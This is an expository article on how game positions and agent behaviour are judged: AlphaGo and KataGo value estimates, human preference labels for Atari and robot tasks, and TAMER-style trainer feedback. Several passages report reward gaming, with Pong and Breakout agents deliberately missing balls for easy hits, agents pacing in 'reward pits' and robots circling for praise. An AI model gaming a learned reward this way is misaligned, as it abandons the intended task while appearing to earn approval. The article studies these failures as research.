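During a game, AlphaGo averaged its value network's estimate for each position it reached in its search with the result of a rollout. In a rollout, a much faster and weaker player finishes the game for both sides. The average mixes values under two policies, so it may not be exact for either. Equal weights still worked best, and the version that used them won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

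### Move 37 of the second game

In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone) on the fifth line from the edge, one line higher than usual. Playing that high lets White take more territory beneath the stone in exchange for giving Black influence toward the center, and that influence is very hard to count so early in the game.

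One commentator said, "I think we're seeing an original move", and checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture. His reaction shows surprise, but not whether he thought the move had made Black's position worse. The American professional Michael Redmond already knew who had won when he praised the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening in Google's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

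According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, when professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. The report gives no percentage. It concerns a later stage than move 37, so it can't show how much that move added to AlphaGo's chances.

Lee won game four against AlphaGo after a brilliant 78th move. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that the program had given this move a one-in-ten-thousand chance. That figure estimates how likely a player was to choose the move, not how likely the player was to win, and an unlikely move can be excellent or terrible.

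Observers also disagreed about where Lee lost the second game. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's mistakes in the endgame, when he was short of time. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) said that AlphaGo had outclassed him in the center during the middlegame. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a spectator recalled that, around move 150, a top-ranked professional had seen almost no mistakes by Lee. Lee said he had never felt ahead.

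These judgments are about which moves decided the result as well as who was ahead. If AlphaGo's confident estimate at the midway point was right, Lee's endgame mistakes may have lost him his last chances, but they did not turn a level game into a loss. The AlphaGo researcher said it is generally quite difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive.

He also thought move 37 could challenge long-held beliefs about the game. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) cited it as a creative play that had shown AI's potential. The move became famous partly because AlphaGo went on to win, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often professionals misjudge moves.

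Other moves from the match would give a different impression. In game four, AlphaGo answered Lee's 78th move with a mistake and lost from a strong position. In game five, Redmond thought AlphaGo's 48th move looked like a mistake, while Google suggested that an odd early move might have been a creative new idea. Estimating an error rate for professionals or for AlphaGo would require many positions chosen without regard to what happened next.

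### Winning probability and points

Some of the disagreement in game two may have come from using different scales. Professionals often count expected points, while AlphaGo estimated the chance of winning. The British Go Association put Black only a few points ahead when Lee resigned.

Suppose Black is heading for a three-point win. A commentator whose counts have a typical error of five points would find Black ahead only about 73% of the time, and could reasonably call the game too close to judge. An engine with a typical error of 1.5 points could be about 98% sure that Black will win. Both could expect Black to win by three points and differ only in how certain they are.

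KataGo reports both scales. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu explains that a win or a loss is a crude training signal, because it depends on two more detailed facts: the final margin and the owner of each point. KataGo learns to predict these as well. One part of its training rewards a forecast for giving the exact margin a high probability, and another rewards it for being close. If p(x) is the probability that a player wins by x points, with losses as negative numbers, then

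$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{x>0} p(x), \qquad \text{expected margin} = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

Komi usually includes half a point (it was 7.5 in the match against Lee), which rules out a tie. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a player's chance of winning therefore equals their expected score, unlike in chess, where the expected score also includes half the chance of a draw.

The two scales can rank moves differently. In the following invented example, White is ahead and has two choices.

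| White's move | Possible results | Chance of winning | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wins by 2.5 (98%) or loses by 1.5 (2%) | 98% | 2.4 points |
| Ambitious | Wins by 12.5 (85%) or loses by 7.5 (15%) | 85% | 9.5 points |

The safe move gives up about seven points but is still correct because it raises the chance of winning by 13 percentage points. Even when both read the board correctly, a rater who thinks in points would call the move a serious mistake, while one who thinks in winning chances would recommend it.

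Engines give up points once they are well ahead. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) examines a game in which Black, probably with an engine's help, lost an average of only 0.16 points per move until move 61. By then Black had a 98% chance of winning, and Black's later moves lost more points, which the paper treats as a further sign of an engine.

Winning probability can also exaggerate small differences. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that the win rates of earlier engines fluctuated dramatically when the score was close. Near the end, one small mistake can turn a half-point lead from a certain win into a certain loss. The expected margin is steadier, but it doesn't show how much a lost point affects the chance of winning.

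Both scales depend on komi, which isn't visible on the board. With a seven-point lead on the board, Black wins if komi is 6.5 and loses if it is 7.5. In one test position in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), White is five points behind on the board but wins by 4.5 with a komi of 9.5. Even on an empty board, the engine Leela Zero gives Black a 46.5% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5, according to an amateur who posts as Uberdude.

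KataGo's estimates of winning probability and score both assume that KataGo will play both sides for the rest of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that KataGo learns to estimate winning probability by predicting the results of games against itself. The researchers also trained opponents that beat KataGo, so an estimate that is accurate for self-play may be a poor guide against an unfamiliar style.

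### What professionals' moves and comments can show

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which Go players estimated winning chances or margins for comparison with an engine's estimates, though one may exist outside the English-language literature. The evidence about their judgment therefore comes from commentary and the quality of their moves.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) measures how far human moves fall short of an engine's standard. In the early and middle parts of games, the average gap was 3.43 for about 495,000 moves by winners and 3.88 for a similar number by losers. The difference is reliable but small. The study's rank statistics imply that a randomly chosen move by a winner is closer to the engine's standard than a randomly chosen move by a loser only about 53% of the time.

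Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals' error rates in balanced positions rose through the late middlegame, as fights accumulated. This suggests that complicated positions are harder to play, but it doesn't show how accurately professionals judge who is ahead. A player can find the best move while misjudging the score, just as the backgammon networks ranked moves correctly even though their value estimates were inaccurate.

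Commentary comes closer to a rating, but a professional may revise an opinion after seeing the engine's. In an informal game, the European champion Fan Hui played one reply to an AlphaGo move, but in his commentary afterward he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted. Silver and colleagues don't say whether he had seen the prediction before he changed his mind.

Older commentary avoids this problem because engines could not have influenced it. For example, Uberdude added Leela Zero's percentages to notes that the professional An Younggil wrote in 2011. A researcher could collect many such pairs of notes and percentages, but would still have to convert An's words into numbers, as with the symbols in chess.

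Professionals also often judge a move without rating the position. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan asked the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang about an exchange of moves in one of AlphaGo's self-play games. They said it was unusual but lost nothing. In reinforcement learning terms, they gave the exchange an advantage of about zero, which is compatible with any view of who was winning.

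## Atari games and simulated robots: comparing clips of one or two seconds

Gu and Zhou judged a short exchange of moves without saying who was winning the game. People who help train programs on video games and simulated robots often do something similar, although they are not experts and see only a second or two of play. The standard version of this method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a program to learn a task without access to the score, so they showed people two clips of its behavior at a time and asked which was better. They used seven Atari games and eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to run, hop or balance.

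### What the contractors had to judge

Contractors gave most of the answers. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Contractors could pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

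The task left less to interpretation than a request to score a chess position. Contractors had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only the events they saw. In an Atari game, they had to ignore whether one program had more lives or was on a later level. If the program had already lost its life when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average.

In reinforcement learning terms, the contractors compared partial returns (the rewards within each clip) and ignored the value of the state at the end of the clip. They therefore didn't have to predict the rest of the game or assume who would play it. If a Pong clip ends with the ball about to pass the program's paddle, a rater who follows the instructions gives no penalty, because the program hasn't lost the point yet.

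The instructions also set the goal. In the racing game Enduro, one version instructed people to favor clips in which the program passes as many cars as possible, while another instructed them to favor clips in which it stays level with the other cars. A clip of the program overtaking five cars is good under the first goal and bad under the second.

Raters still had to use some judgment. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to compare movement to the right first, and use height to decide if the clips were "roughly tied". Suppose one robot moves 1.1 meters and the other moves 1.0 meter but jumps higher. One rater might pick the robot that went further, while another, following the same instructions, might call the distances tied and pick the one that jumped higher.

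### Turning one answer into a reward for each step

The answers trained a neural network, the reward model, which predicts a reward r̂ for each step of play. Meanwhile, the playing program tried to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and its new behavior supplied the next clips. The link between rewards and answers is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

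Here σ¹ and σ² are the clips, and o and a are what the program observes and does at each step. If the predicted rewards in the clips add up to 3 and 2, the rater should prefer the first clip with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. Tesauro's backgammon network used the same S-shaped curve, with a score for a board in place of the total for a clip. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where a difference in Elo points predicts who will win.

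Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \Big( \mu \log \hat P + (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P) \Big)$$

P̂ is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip, and μ is 1 if she chose the first clip, 0 if she chose the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example, the loss increases by 0.31 if she chooses the first clip and by 1.31 if she chooses the second.

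An Atari clip has 25 steps, and the rater doesn't indicate which of them made it better. The training has to do this credit assignment for her. Differentiating the loss for one comparison gives the effect on a single step of the first clip:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = \hat P - \mu$$

The right-hand side is the same for every t. If the model gave the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen and the rater chose it, each of its 25 steps gets an upward push of 0.27, and each step of the other clip gets an equal downward push. A step in which the program destroys an enemy ship gets no more credit than a step in the same clip in which nothing happens.

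The network can distinguish useful steps only because uneventful ones appear in both clips. Suppose the preferred clip has 24 uneventful steps and one explosion, while the other has 25 uneventful steps. If the network treats all uneventful steps alike, training pushes their predicted reward up 24 times and down 25 times, for a net change of one push down. The explosion's predicted reward gets one push up. Over many comparisons, it rises relative to that of uneventful steps.

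This works less well for events that usually occur together. If every clip that shows a successful shot also shows the explosion, the clip's total is the same whether the model credits the shot, credits the explosion or splits the credit between them. Clips that end between the two events can teach the model to credit the explosion, provided that the rater gives no credit for a shot whose result she hasn't seen. If she rewards the shot because she expects it to hit, the program may learn to shoot whether or not it hits anything.

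The formula also assumes that raters give an event at the start of a clip as much weight as one at the end, although Christiano and colleagues note that they could have added a discount. It further assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, an assumption that later researchers tested with a delivery game.

### Allowing for random answers

According to the formula, a rater should almost never prefer a much worse clip. People do make such mistakes, though, and Christiano and colleagues reasoned that the rate doesn't fall to zero even when the difference is extreme. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so the predicted probability becomes

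$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The table shows this effect for different gaps between the two clips' total rewards. The last column follows from the formula if two raters share the same reward function and answer independently.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better clip, no random answers | With 10% random answers | Chance that two such raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
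| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 59% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 94.996% | 90% |

The chance of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. This cap keeps a single mistaken answer from distorting the rewards. At a gap of 10, choosing the worse clip would add 10 to the loss without the cap but only 3 with it.

Under these assumptions, two raters with identical goals would agree at most 90.5% of the time, and far less often on close pairs. Raters who agree 75% of the time could therefore have identical goals if many of the clips they compared were similar.

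Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% rather than estimating it from repeated answers. They also fitted one reward function to all the answers in a run, even when several contractors had given them. If one contractor consistently cares more about height and another about speed, the formula can represent their disagreement only as randomness.

### Comparisons, scores and the length of a clip

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially in robot control. Tesauro had argued for comparisons in backgammon for much the same reason. Neither he nor Christiano's group gave figures for how consistent people were in either format.

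The researchers tested both formats, comparisons and exact totals, with synthetic labels that a program computed from the true reward. In robot control, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In Atari games, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Computed labels are always consistent, so this experiment tested how well programs learn from each format and can't show which one people find easier.

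With very short clips, raters spent much of their time just working out what was happening. With longer clips, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this proportional growth held, and used clips of 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games.

The program learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less per frame. In robot control, single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result. In Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. A still image of Pong, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so two raters could imagine opposite outcomes. Even a clip of 1.7 seconds is a tiny part of a long game, and it may begin after the decision that caused what the rater sees.

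### How well human labels worked

For each robot task, Christiano and colleagues trained one program on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. Depending on the task, the 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 to 700 synthetic ones.

The researchers had made the comparison fairer by removing penalties for strong joint forces from the robots' reward functions. Nobody can see these forces in a video, so if the penalties had stayed, raters would have disagreed with the synthetic labels however carefully they watched.

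Human labels did significantly better than synthetic labels on one task, which used a four-legged robot called the Ant. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning. The human labels probably did better because of the instruction, since the synthetic labels followed a different rule.

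For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the shortfall: mistakes by raters, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and the uneven pace at which answers arrived, which could concentrate them on a few kinds of situation. They did not measure how much each contributed.

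In Qbert, a player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their color while avoiding enemies. The program trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. The researchers thought short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to evaluate, but they did not test this by showing raters longer ones.

Human answers helped in Enduro. A program that explores at random rarely passes another car, so synthetic labels gave it little to learn from. Human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing cars, and the program trained on their answers did better than one that learned from the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. The answers helped because raters could see where a clip was heading and give credit to a car that was catching up with another but hadn't yet passed it.

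These results are weak evidence about how well people judge play in general. Every human result came from a single run, while the synthetic results were averages of five runs for robots and three for Atari games. One of the researchers labelled two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. On tasks where human and synthetic labels gave close results, a second run with other contractors could have changed which did better.

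### When raters rewarded the wrong thing

A year later, many of the same researchers compared human and synthetic labels again in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They used nine Atari games and first trained the program to imitate an expert's games. Contractors then compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips. As before, the clips were 1.7 seconds long and the contractors were told to judge only what they saw.

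Human labels led to better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game. Results were similar in most games, but clearly worse with human labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. As in 2017, each setup had only one run with human labels.

Ibarz and colleagues examined the reward models to see what had gone wrong. In Pong and Breakout, the raters had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The program learned that it was sometimes worth missing the ball, because the next one would be easy to hit. For example, with invented numbers, if the reward model gives +1 for a hit and −0.5 for a miss, a deliberate miss followed by an easy hit earns +0.5.

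Most 1.7-second clips of Pong probably contain no point, so a rater who has to choose may reasonably prefer the player who returned the ball. The 2017 instructions for Breakout even began their description of good play with hitting the ball. In Pong, a return matters because it keeps the player in the rally, so the rater is judging what the hit may lead to. The reward model, however, assigns reward to the hit itself.

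In Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores a dangerous underground maze. Raters penalized deaths, although the game's score does not. The program became passive, which reduces the risk of dying but makes finding treasure less likely.

Raters also preferred clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the program repeated the same fruitless behavior, though it could have helped with games that require long exploration. Suppose a rater prefers a clip in which the character walks toward a key because she wants it to reach the key. The reward model may give reward for every step in that direction, so the program can collect the reward again by walking back and forth.

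Rewarding progress had helped in Enduro a year earlier. Part of the difference may be that a car that keeps catching up with others also passes many of them, while a character can approach a key repeatedly without taking it.

Ordinary mistakes explain less of the problem. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human raters. The allowance of 10% random answers implies 5% wrong answers on clear pairs, the low end of that range. When they added errors to synthetic labels at such rates, the errors had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the difference between the raters' goal and the game's score is therefore the more likely cause.

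Learning Qbert from human labels also proved more feasible than it had seemed in 2017. The model trained on those labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the program had covered one tile or two, but its rewards matched the true score well over 1,000 steps, about 67 seconds of play. Errors in individual clips can cancel over a longer period. If they are independent, adding up 40 clips multiplies the typical error by only about 6, while the total reward grows 40 times. The program also had an expert's games to imitate, which may have helped it get past the first level.

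In Enduro, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips could differ by a single point. A person would probably call a tie, but the synthetic labeller always chose the clip with the higher score. The reward model could not reproduce many of these choices, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. The program still learned to play well because the model had captured important events such as crashes. A reward model can therefore fail to predict perfectly consistent labels, as if they were noisy, and some of these errors may do no harm.

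Like Tesauro's records of chosen moves, both human and synthetic comparisons show which option was preferred but not by how much. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this made it hard to learn how much more the program could gain by bringing all the divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

### Measuring labellers against a reference

Neither of these early papers reports how often two contractors agreed on the same pair of clips. Some later work measures how often people's answers match a reference, such as the true reward or an expert's choice. A low match rate can mean that people make mistakes, that the reference leaves out something they care about, or both.

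In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots themselves, with 60 pairs for each size of gap in the true reward. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank, as the 2017 formula predicts. However, they knew the purpose of the experiment, and each match rate came from only 60 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the true rate is 80%.

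The finding matters because training programs often choose the closest pairs on purpose. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and showed raters the pairs where the models' predictions differed most. Mu and colleagues showed mathematically that this tends to select clips with similar returns. They also simulated a labeller who can't tell two runs apart if their returns differ by less than 30% of the recent average. On four robot tasks, that labeller could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs selected this way. The 2017 contractors may therefore have looked less consistent than they would have on randomly chosen pairs, as chess annotators might if they mark mainly doubtful positions.

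Training annotators and filtering their labels can raise their agreement with experts considerably. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. In one simulated driving task, a left turn across an intersection, workers agreed more with experts after seeing five examples with explanations. Removing the labels of workers who did badly on pairs the experts had already judged raised agreement further, to 98%, so part of this agreement comes from selection.

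If two workers each match the experts on 98% of the same clips, they must match each other on at least 96%. That agreement is high, but it applies to one task after filtering, and the experts were the researchers themselves.

Yuan and colleagues also had five people choose the most and least humanlike of three videos of a walking robot. All five agreed on the most humanlike video, and four agreed on the least. This compares people's judgments directly, but three videos, deliberately made different, are far too few for a general estimate. The one dissenting answer cut agreement on the least humanlike video to 6 of the 10 possible pairs of people.

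At the other extreme, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) reports how often one person's preferences matched a hand-designed reward for a drone's maneuvers. The annotator compared 1,000 pairs of clips and called 76 ties. In 561 of the other 924 pairs, or 60.7%, the annotator chose the clip with the higher reward. Chance alone would give about 50%, since the annotator chose the first clip about half the time and the first clip had the higher reward about half the time.

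The researchers attribute the low figure to the reward, not the annotator, because they think the reward fails to capture what an observer values in acrobatic flight. This explanation is supported by a policy trained on the annotator's choices, which performed a difficult loop both in simulation and on a real drone. Many of the choices may still have been inconsistent. With one annotator and no reported repeats, we can't tell from the figure whether the annotator's standard was better than the reward or just less steady.

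The instructions given to raters can also make their labels disagree with synthetic ones. According to *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the instructions for one widely used set of human labels for MuJoCo robots count an unstable landing against a clip, even if the robot travels further. An unstable landing matters mainly because the robot may fall afterward. The 2017 rule for the Hopper favors whichever robot goes further, so if that robot lands unstably, a careful rater would give opposite answers under the two sets of instructions.

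### Can training results measure the quality of labels?

Many researchers judge human labels indirectly, by how well a program plays after learning from them. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games and trained programs on recorded play. The table shows average game scores and their standard deviations over three runs.

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on synthetic labels | Trained on crowd labels |
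|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels have the higher average in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is much smaller than the spread between runs. The gains are larger in Breakout and Qbert, two of the games where human labels had done badly in the earlier experiments, so those failures did not show that people can't judge the games.

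Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward misses, but the result also depends heavily on how the program learns. They reported results on nine sets of recorded robot play, using a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. With one learning algorithm and a simple reward model, programs trained on crowd labels averaged 52, compared with 75 for synthetic labels. With the same algorithm but a reward model that can give some moments in a clip more weight than others, the same crowd labels led to an average of 72, compared with 63 for synthetic labels.

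People may give most of the weight to a few moments in a clip, as Yuan and colleagues suspect. Either way, we can't tell from a program's final score how consistent its labellers were.

### Simulated disagreement

Because human labels are expensive, researchers often simulate imperfect labellers. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) describes several. One gives the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, which is twice the error rate that the 2017 allowance implies for clear pairs. Another gives later steps more weight, with a discount of 0.9 per step, so the first step in a 50-step clip counts about 0.6% as much as the last. This labeller always gives the same answer to the same pair, but it will often disagree with a labeller who weighs all the steps equally.

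*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates differences between people as well as random errors. The simulated users differ in how they weight three features of a robot's movement, and the researchers then alter 16% or 28% of the labels. They chose these percentages to test their method, not to estimate how often real people disagree.

Real crowd labels may contain the same mixture. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reuses the labels that Yuan and colleagues collected and suggests that these labels may follow several patterns of preference, which a method designed for a single annotator would struggle to capture. It does not compare individual workers to test this.

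The standard formula can give the same result whether workers disagree with each other or each worker wavers. Suppose 60% of workers always prefer the faster of two robots and 40% always prefer the steadier one. If the formula doesn't allow for random answers, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The same gap describes a single person who slightly prefers speed and picks the faster robot 60% of the time. Asking each worker about the same pair twice would separate the two cases, because workers with fixed preferences would always repeat their answers, while the wavering person would do so only 52% of the time.

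## Trainers whose feedback changes as the learner improves

A person training a program while it acts may later give different feedback on the same behavior because the program has improved and she now expects more of it. Whether the two responses conflict depends on what her feedback means, and researchers have interpreted it in different ways.

### Feedback as a verdict on each action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for learning from a person who watches a program act and presses one key to reward it or another to punish it. TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up the feedback it expects to get later.

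According to Knox and Stone, TAMER doesn't need to calculate an action's long-term effects because an attentive trainer has already considered them. In Tetris, the player stacks falling pieces to complete horizontal lines. A trainer who sees a piece cover a gap can punish that placement at once because she knows the gap will cause trouble later. TAMER therefore leaves most of the credit assignment to the trainer and treats her feedback as a judgment of the action's long-run worth. In fast games, it still has to spread each feedback signal over the last few actions, since people take at least 0.2 seconds to react.

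After two practice runs, nine people trained Tetris programs that cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Three of the four methods in the researchers' comparison table had learned almost nothing after 100 games, although two of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

Knox and Stone also suspected that feedback is a "moving target", because trainers probably raise their standards as the program improves. They had not tested this, but they recommended learning methods that could adjust if the feedback changed.

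### Why a program might circle for praise

Another approach is to treat feedback as ordinary reward and have the program maximize the total over time. This can fail badly because trainers tend to be generous. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed 46 people who had trained TAMER programs and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris programs couldn't clear even ten lines per game.

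Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step toward a goal and nothing for a step away. The robot is one step from the goal, where the task ends. It can finish and collect +1, or it can step back and forth forever and collect +1 every second step. With a discount factor of γ, the second plan is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The table compares the two plans. Its last column shows the value of finishing if the robot then returned straight to the start and kept earning +1 per step.

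| Discount factor | Finishing, if the task ends | Stepping back and forth | Finishing, if the task continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

A robot that considers only the next reward finishes the task. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot can earn more by circling than by finishing, which Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem. The trainer could make finishing worthwhile by giving a reward of about 50 for reaching the goal. She could also punish each step back as strongly as she rewards each step forward, so that the robot gains nothing by circling.

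### How far ahead the program should look

Knox and Stone first tested this with models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. All 19 models led to the worst possible result with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with a factor of 0.99. In general, programs that looked further ahead collected more predicted reward but performed the task worse. However, the trainers had worked with programs that considered only immediate feedback, and might have given different feedback to one that looked further ahead.

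The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, taught a robot to cross a small grid. Each trainer's robot used one of five discount factors throughout training: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The groups for these values had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers, respectively. The shortest route took 19 steps, and training ended after the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

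Success fell as the discount factor rose. Robots with a factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than those with a factor of 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44), but these groups were too small to rule out a real difference. In 35 of the 42 models of trainers' feedback, the robot could earn a net positive reward by going around in a circuit.

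The trainers also adapted to the robot. When its discount factor was 0, all the trainers in the group gave more reward than punishment, while most of those in the 0.99 and 1 groups gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the difference suggests that feedback depends partly on how the learner reacts.

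These results favor a short-sighted learner, but they don't show that the trainers were short-sighted. A trainer who rewards a step because it leads toward the goal has already looked ahead, so a program that adds future rewards to that judgment may count the same benefit twice.

Whether the task ends at the goal also matters, as the last column of the table suggests. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) changed the grid task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the stream of rewards. Performance was then generally high for every discount factor below 1. Generous feedback still caused problems when the program updated its estimates mainly for places near the robot, a common shortcut in larger tasks.

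### Training a virtual dog

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly whether people judge the same action differently depending on the learner's past behavior. People on Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

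The dog behaved in one of three ways. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest allowed route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three behaviors.

After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included praise and treats on one side, scolding and a mild electric shock on the other, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Participants trained the dog for three rounds, but their feedback had no effect on its behavior, which the researchers had programmed in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw bad behavior, another alright behavior and the third good behavior. In the last round, all three groups saw alright behavior.

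The important measurement was the feedback on the first step of the last round, when all the dogs made the same move from the same square.

| Change in the dog's behavior | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving (bad, then alright) | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady (always alright) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading (good, then alright) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The improving group's feedback was significantly higher than the steady group's and the degrading group's (p < 0.01 for both). The latter two groups did not differ reliably from each other.

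The evidence that people reward the step after an improvement is weaker. The improving group's feedback was significantly above zero only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. People in this group also disagreed. Their mean feedback was 9.8, but at least half of them gave about 24 or more, so the rest must have averaged below zero.

The experiment shows that people with different experience of a dog tend to judge the same step differently. It doesn't show the same person reversing her judgment, because each participant belonged to only one group.

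### The same action, worth 5 both times

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret this kind of feedback as an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's own average from that state. Suppose a learner can choose between three actions worth 3, 5 and 7 points in the long run. The table shows the feedback that the 5-point action should get as the learner's habits change.

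| What the learner usually does | Learner's average | Feedback on the action worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action worth 3 | 3 | +2 |
| Takes the actions worth 3 and 5 equally often | 4 | +1 |
| Takes the action worth 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Takes the action worth 7 | 7 | −2 |

The trainer rewards the action with +2 when the learner averages 3 and punishes it with −2 when the learner averages 7. If a researcher reads these labels as values, they contradict each other, and their average of 0 suggests that the action is worth nothing. The labels agree when the researcher treats them as advantages and adds back the learner's average, because 3 + 2 and 7 − 2 both equal 5.

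To make this correction, the researcher has to know what the trainer thought the learner would usually do. The trainer can't see the learner's policy and has to infer it from behavior. Suppose an action is worth 5 and the learner averages 3, but the trainer thinks it averages 4. She will give +1 instead of +2, and the researcher, adding that to the real average of 3, will calculate a value of 4.

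Comparing two actions from the same state avoids the problem, because the learner's average cancels out. If one action is worth 5 and another is worth 6, their feedback is +2 and +3 when the learner averages 3, and −2 and −1 when it averages 7. The difference is one point both times. Two clips that start from different states may have different averages, so comparing their feedback doesn't guarantee the same ranking.

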